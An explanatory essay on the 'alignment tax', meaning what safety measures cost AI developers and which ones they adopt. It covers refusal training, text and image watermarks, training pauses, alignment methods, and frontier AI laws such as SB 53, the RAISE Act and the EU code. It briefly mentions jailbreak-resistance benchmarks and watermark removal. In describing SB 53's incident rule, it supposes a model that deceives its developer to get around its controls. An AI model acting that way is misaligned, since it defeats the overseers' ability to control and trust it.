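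Publishing a system prompt takes even less effort, because the text already exists. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its model before a conversation begins. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts and a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had published only a description, and xAI only some of its system prompts. The other six companies had published neither.

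These measures are cheap to carry out, but they can expose a company to embarrassment. Suppose a whistleblower policy costs $100,000 to write, and the company expects it to raise the yearly chance of a $20 million scandal by five percentage points. The expected loss is $1 million a year, ten times the cost of writing the policy. In the decision rule from the argument about competition, the tax c is tiny, but the developer's other benefits, m, are negative. A company that thinks this way will not publish the policy, even if the public would gain a great deal from it.

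Counting the feared scandal as part of the tax would save the strong form only by making it true by definition.

### Costly measures that some companies adopt

Refusal training has a positive tax for most customers, and nearly every developer uses it. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which the institute included in its evidence, tests how models respond to harmful requests. On its simplest test, all eight companies with results scored at least 0.81 out of 1. On HarmBench, which includes attempts to get around a model's safeguards, scores ranged from 0.47 for Mistral to 0.99 for OpenAI and Alibaba. The companies all seem willing to train their models to refuse an obvious request for help with a crime, but some do much less to make the refusals withstand these attempts.

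Chinese rules on refusals don't explain Alibaba's high score by themselves, because DeepSeek operates under the same rules and scored 0.68.

Anthropic made a more expensive choice in February 2026, when it refused a contract that would have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its existing agreement was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering commanders to remove its products within 180 days. In March, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging that the designation was illegal retaliation for protected speech.

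OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified military networks two days after Anthropic's public refusal. A customer moved to a rival, as the argument from competition predicts, but Anthropic kept its restrictions. The contrast between the two companies is smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance to its agreement after public criticism, and it says its safeguards keep its models from powering autonomous weapons.

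This case is only a partial test of the claim, because Anthropic restricted how a customer could use its model and did not make the model itself safer. The restrictions may also have helped Anthropic recruit staff or attract other customers.

### Watermarks in text and images

Watermarking allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI adopted one version of the measure years before the other.

A language model often has several equally good choices for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks one at random. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark takes this randomness from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

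Suppose, as a simplification, that the model always has two equally good options. Ordinary text would match the key 20 times in a row with probability

(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in a million

With only five choices, the probability is 1 in 32. This is why detection works poorly on short passages.

By August 2024, OpenAI had had a working text watermark for about two years but had not released it. Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on two surveys OpenAI conducted in April 2023. People around the world supported, by four to one, a tool for detecting AI text. But 69% of ChatGPT users thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not.

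Survey respondents may not do what they say they would. Assuming those users used ChatGPT an average amount, it would have lost about 6% of its use if they had cut back by a fifth, and 30% if they had left altogether. Either loss would have been far larger than the cost of running the watermark.

OpenAI also had technical doubts about watermarking ChatGPT's text. Its internal documents described the method as 99.9% effective, but the company said people could defeat it by having another AI model reword the text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. OpenAI also worried that a watermark would stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

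OpenAI treated images differently. It began attaching signed metadata to its images in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Most users never notice the metadata, and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot. In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID, a hidden pattern developed by Google DeepMind that survives many such changes. As the claim predicts, the company adopted the marks that users wouldn't notice and held back the one that might drive them away.

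Google complicates this account, because it was watermarking Gemini's text before the EU required it. Users who were shown watermarked answers did not rate them significantly differently from how other users rated unwatermarked ones. But according to the institute, Google offered its detection tool only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers on a waiting list, so a student who used Gemini for an essay had little reason to fear that a teacher would check for the watermark. The alignment tax of a text watermark may depend more on who can detect it than on the watermark itself.

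The law has since changed what companies do. On August 2, 2026, the EU began enforcing a rule that AI providers must mark generated content in a machine-detectable form. The institute had found no watermark in Claude's text in June, but Anthropic now watermarks text from its new models. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU on October 5, "to comply with the EU AI Act". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that customers cannot turn Claude's watermark off, and that Anthropic disclosed it on a help page instead of announcing it as a product feature.

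Anthropic reports that its watermark adds no tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, so extra computation cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI waited for the law. Fear of losing customers to a rival without a watermark can explain the wait, and a rule that binds every company removes much of that fear. Anthropic uses its watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit watermarking to one region, whereas OpenAI announced text marking only for the EU.

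Neither company appears to have published figures on whether customers left. Some people dislike the marks. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports that a tool for removing them collected thousands of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a day, though starring a project takes little effort. The worry about false accusations has some basis. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear in text that Claude only translated or proofread.

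### What confuses the comparison

Developers' pledges to pause are an unreliable guide to what they will do, because a pledge requires no action until something triggers it. In 2024, a list of these pledges would have suggested that the industry was willing to accept a very high alignment tax, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped theirs. Yet Anthropic paused some training within six months of dropping its pledge.

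Policies can mislead in the same way. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblower policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from criticizing it. OpenAI has outsiders test its models, but it told the institute that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported a similar gap between words and conduct in the index's previous edition.

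Outsiders can also miss safety measures that companies do take. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the institute could not grade them on it. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that spends heavily on security without talking about it from one that spends nothing.

Figures for the tax come mostly from companies that adopted the measure. Suppose a classifier would add 2% to one company's costs and 15% to another's. If only the first company adopts it and publishes its figure, readers will conclude that the classifier adds 2% to costs and that the second company rejected it despite the low cost. OpenAI's user survey is a rare record of what a company feared from a measure it had not adopted, and it became public only because a newspaper obtained it.

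Adoption can also lower the tax. Anthropic made its classifiers much cheaper after it began using them. Google DeepMind developed its text watermark and published the method in 2024, and Anthropic used a version of it two years later. Comparing today's costs with today's users will show that widely used measures are cheap, even if the first companies adopted them when they were expensive.

When companies expect a law, it is hard to tell whether they are adopting safety measures voluntarily. OpenAI added SynthID to images less than three months before the EU's rule took effect. Five companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary but is meant to help companies meet legal duties, so signing it is weak evidence of what a company would do without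 the law. OpenAI's addition of metadata to images is better evidence because it happened more than two years before the EU deadline, although EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act.

Staff pressure can change a company's behavior without changing the alignment tax. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a military contract for analyzing drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, withdrew from bidding for another worth $10 billion, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It removed the weapons rule in February 2025.

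The press can push a company toward measures the public will notice. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour. xAI first blamed its users. Eleven days later, it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the social network X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that the separate Grok app could still make such images. This resembles Shlegeris's example of a company that chooses the measure its critics can see.

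Insurers could also encourage safety by charging careful companies less, but there seems to be little public evidence that a frontier developer has adopted a safety measure to get a lower premium.

### A ranking of methods by their tax

A better test would first rank measures by their tax and then check who uses them. Dung and Mai (2025) come close to such a ranking in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They asked whether each of seven alignment methods is likely to fail if developers are unwilling or unable to accept a safety tax.

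| Method | How it works | Does it depend on accepting a tax? | Known use in leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate a model's answers | No | Standard |
| RLAIF | An AI model rates the answers by written rules | No | In use |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | Shown in research |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal pattern for a concept such as honesty | No | Shown in research |
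| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner | Unclear | None |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act | Yes | None |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits up tasks for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | Yes | None |

The two methods that require developers to accept a tax remain unused in leading models, but two of the four that don't require this also have no known routine use. A low tax seems to make adoption more likely but not to guarantee it.

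The ranking partly depends on adoption. Dung and Mai rate RLHF well partly because companies already use it, and they treat the absence of leading models trained by iterated amplification as a sign of its alignment tax. They base their rating of Scientist AI on the method itself, which they expect to produce much less capable systems for the foreseeable future. Researchers proposed Scientist AI only in 2025, so no company could have built a leading model with it by the time of the rating, whatever its tax. Dung and Mai describe their ratings as exploratory, and the ratings are not entirely consistent. In their table, they mark representation engineering as not dependent on a tax, but in their discussion they describe its tax as moderate.

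One analysis found that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share nearly all their weaknesses, which is a further problem with choosing methods by cost. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same situations, they fail together 10% of the time, and the last nine add no protection. A company that adopts every cheap method may therefore gain less protection than it would if the methods failed independently.

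The ranking and the company comparisons support the weak form of the claim, mainly for measures with a high tax. A very high tax seems to keep companies from using a method if they would have to bear it permanently in every model. Companies have accepted large taxes when these were temporary, as with a pause, or when later work reduced them, as with classifiers. Among measures with a low tax, differences in the tax explain little about adoption. Any frontier developer can afford both RLHF and a whistleblower policy, but RLHF attracts customers, while a whistleblower policy makes it easier for employees to reveal what the company would prefer to keep private.

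## Whether the tax stays low, and what follows for research and law

Every figure so far for the alignment tax comes from an existing model. The tax may be much higher for more capable models, so a company that willingly accepts today's safeguards might refuse the ones its later models need.

### The tax as a curve

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) plots the tax as a curve against how capable a technology has become. The height of the curve shows how much people must have invested in safety by that point to keep the technology safe, as a percentage of what they have invested in capability. This required tax may be more than any developer is willing to accept.

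The shape of the curve depends on the problem. Fire-resistant materials work even for very large buildings, so the tax for fire safety levels off. Computer security has no such solution, because each advance in computing gives attackers new openings. Many problems fall in between. Error-correcting codes, for example, solve the problem of noisy signals but always make communication slightly less efficient.

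Cotton-Barratt expects the curve to have a peak for most dangerous technologies. A weak technology needs little protection, and a mature one needs only routine safeguards, because researchers have already worked out how to make it safe. Between those stages, people have to fund that research as well as the safeguards. The curve could also have several peaks, or none higher than its long-run level. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the highest peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

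Safety is a matter of degree, so each level of risk has its own curve. The following invented figures illustrate this.

| Stage of AI | Tax that keeps the risk at 10% | Tax that keeps the risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 1% | 5% |
| More capable models | 10% | 40% |
| The peak | 50% | 200% |
| Mature technology | 4% | 15% |

Suppose developers will accept a tax of up to 20%. With today's models, that is more than enough to keep the risk below 1%. With more capable models, the risk is between 1% and 10%, and at the peak it is above 10%. Keeping the risk at 1% at the peak would require a tax of 200%, 40 times what today's models need. An observer who looked only at today's models would conclude that voluntary adoption was working well.

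Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate to invest enough in safety. How suddenly the peak arrives probably comes next. Suppose a company has invested $100 billion in capability and $10 billion in safety, which is just enough at a required tax of 10%. It invests another $10 billion in capability, and the more powerful models raise the required tax to 30%. The company now needs a total of

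0.3 × $110 billion = $33 billion

in safety, or $23 billion more than it has invested. Until it catches up, almost all its new spending has to go to safety, which would amount to a pause in capability research. It may not be able to prepare by investing earlier, because some safety work may be possible only once there are capable enough models to study.

### When people cannot judge a model's work

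RLHF has a low tax partly because people can quickly tell which of two answers is better. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike expects this to stop working for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need other AI systems to help with evaluation, and the tools for doing this well were still being developed when he wrote.

A rough calculation shows how much the development tax could rise without such help. Suppose a company needs 33,000 judgments, about the number of prompts for which OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to train InstructGPT. If each judgment takes five minutes and raters earn $50 an hour, the total cost is about $140,000. If each takes five hours from an expert who earns $200 an hour, the total is $33 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but spending more would not help if the experts could not tell good work from bad.

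### If AI systems do the alignment research

Leike is more optimistic about AI systems that do alignment research, because they do not have to compete for customers. Suppose that developing a new model costs $10 billion and that the alignment research for it would cost 1% of that, or $100 million, if an unaligned AI system did it. Using an aligned system instead carries a tax of 1,000%, so the research costs

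$100 million + 10 × $100 million = $1.1 billion

or 11% of the model's development cost. A tax that would ruin a commercial product adds only about a tenth to the total budget.

This works only if the tax stays about the same from one generation of models to the next. If the cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one doubled with each generation, the research would take 11%, 22%, 44% and then 88% of a model's development cost. The example also depends on the research being a small part of the budget before the tax. If the research took 20% of the development cost without a tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 220%.

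Leike also considers a single discovery that would solve the alignment problem for all later models. The tax then matters only if it makes the discovery cost more than humanity could raise in time. If humanity could raise $100 billion, it could afford a 1,000% tax on $5 billion of research, for a total of $55 billion, but not the same tax on $10 billion of research, for a total of $110 billion.

In both cases, somebody has to be able to tell whether the research is right. An aligned system that is ten times as expensive can still be useful, but a system whose research mistakes nobody can find could make later models less safe.

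A developer could also reserve expensive safeguards for its most dangerous tasks, as the EA Forum essay *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes. If 0.1% of an AI system's actions cost 100 times as much as usual, the average cost per action is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.1

which is a tax of about 10%. The expensive actions might include training a frontier model or changing a major company's database. But the developer has to identify these tasks correctly and keep them few. If 2% of actions needed the expensive treatment, the system would cost about three times as much to run.

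### The case for technical work

Technical research aims to reduce the tax, which is one of Christiano's two responses to it. An advantage of this approach is that a measure with a low enough tax needs no enforcement, so companies can adopt it even in countries that have no AI law. Publishing a safety technique also lets competitors use it, which is part of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top".

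Research can also move faster than legislation. In his June essay, Amodei complained that Congress may need several years to act, and that AI could be transformed in that time. New York's legislature passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 months later, in January 2027. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, it grows about 32-fold in 18 months.

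But reducing the tax may not be enough to get companies to adopt safety measures. Most still skip some nearly free ones, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, because they gain nothing from them or fear embarrassment.

### The case for rules

Research cannot reduce the burden of some safety measures. Researchers might find a faster way to test a model, but a 60-day waiting period will always take 60 days. A rule that applies to every company can still make the wait easier to accept, because no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting. But all the companies would lose some revenue, and the public would wait longer for any benefits from the models.

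Rules also bind companies that would not adopt a measure voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a single company could endanger the public by defecting, even if every other developer were careful. Voluntary adoption by most of the industry therefore protects much less against a catastrophe than against everyday harms, where each careful company reduces the total.

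### Objections to rules

One objection is that a law may require the wrong measure and be hard to change. If lawmakers had required separate classifiers for requests and answers in early 2025, when that was the best published design, Anthropic might have had to keep running them after it found a design that used about a twenty-ninth of the compute and seemed to protect better. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

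Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to disclose what they do while letting them choose their methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point for this reason. But a company can disclose weak safeguards and still comply.

Another objection is that rivals abroad may be exempt. If Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days delayed a company by 20 to 30 days per model, a company that trained four models a year would lose 80 to 120 days a year to an exempt rival. At that rate, a six-month lead would last about a year and a half to a little over two years.

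Amodei would also slow the rivals down. According to Stanton, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centers abroad, and protect model weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. If these measures worked, a safety rule would use up less of the lead. They would not affect exempt developers in friendly countries, who would need similar safety rules.

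Rules and technical work also help each other. Lawmakers can more easily require a measure that companies know how to carry out at a reasonable cost. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) notes in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. A year earlier, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models, keep the ability to shut them down and submit to annual outside audits. Two bills are not much evidence, but they fit the idea that voluntary practice makes a law easier to pass.

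### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must summarize their assessments of its catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

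Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. If a model broke into another company's systems without causing death, injury or catastrophic damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

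The law largely lets a company decide what its framework says. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A model that earns $50 million a month earns $1 million in about 15 hours, so the fine alone would not stop a company from breaking its own framework to avoid a week's delay, though bad publicity might. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out.

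New York's RAISE Act is similar. As amended by *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), it requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for violations after the first. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and help fund the office that oversees them, which can add reporting requirements. The final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law modeled on California's approach.

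California has since passed two laws on auditing, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a mandatory register of auditors from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). No California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification, embedded auditors and emergency shutdown.

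The federal government may try to block such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a code of practice sets out how companies can meet them. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as voluntary but the default way to demonstrate compliance, so a company that declines to sign still has to comply with the law by other means.

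The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign must decide before deployment how much risk is acceptable, and assess and reduce their models' risks. Unlike the American state laws, the code also requires outside evaluation, which the drafters kept despite discussions about removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Kris Yotam's wiki's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a great deal while there are few qualified evaluators.

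### The proposals of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
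3. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. This could be the waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Models that did not meet the safety standard for their level of capability could not continue training or go into use.

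Some developers already do much of what the first three principles describe. The last two would cause the largest delays, and a common rule would make the most difference there.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability is not enough on its own because it does not give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

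OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It says the industry should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep careful companies from being left behind. OpenAI cites its September training pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

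OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report, the log perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to below 0.8 for later models. Perplexity mainly tracks progress in pretraining, so a limit based on it could miss dangerous skills gained in later training. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

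### Do the companies want rules for their own benefit?

David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it seeks government rules that favor it. According to InfoQ, he says Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated a draft law covering any model trained with at least 10^25 operations. He puts today's frontier models at about 10^27, a hundred times as much. The draft also counts later training, so a small company that adapted an open model could face audits and embedded evaluators designed for the largest developers.

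The objection has some merit because many of these costs are fixed. A $1 million audit would cost 10% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue, and 0.2% for one with $500 million. A revenue threshold like California's would remove most of this burden. It would also exempt small companies whose models were dangerous, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that such models may need further legislation.

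In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay. He thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt tests and audits Anthropic already uses. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

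The legally required evaluators in the November proposal partly address Karpf's criticism, but a company would still be helping to write the rules that govern it. A company that already has a safeguard gains when a law imposes the same burden on its rivals, whether the safeguard prevents disasters or achieves nothing, so its self-interest does not show whether the rules are good. Lawmakers therefore have to judge each measure by how much it reduces risk, preferably with advice from people the companies do not pay.

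Congress may soon consider such rules, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to work with them on AI safety.
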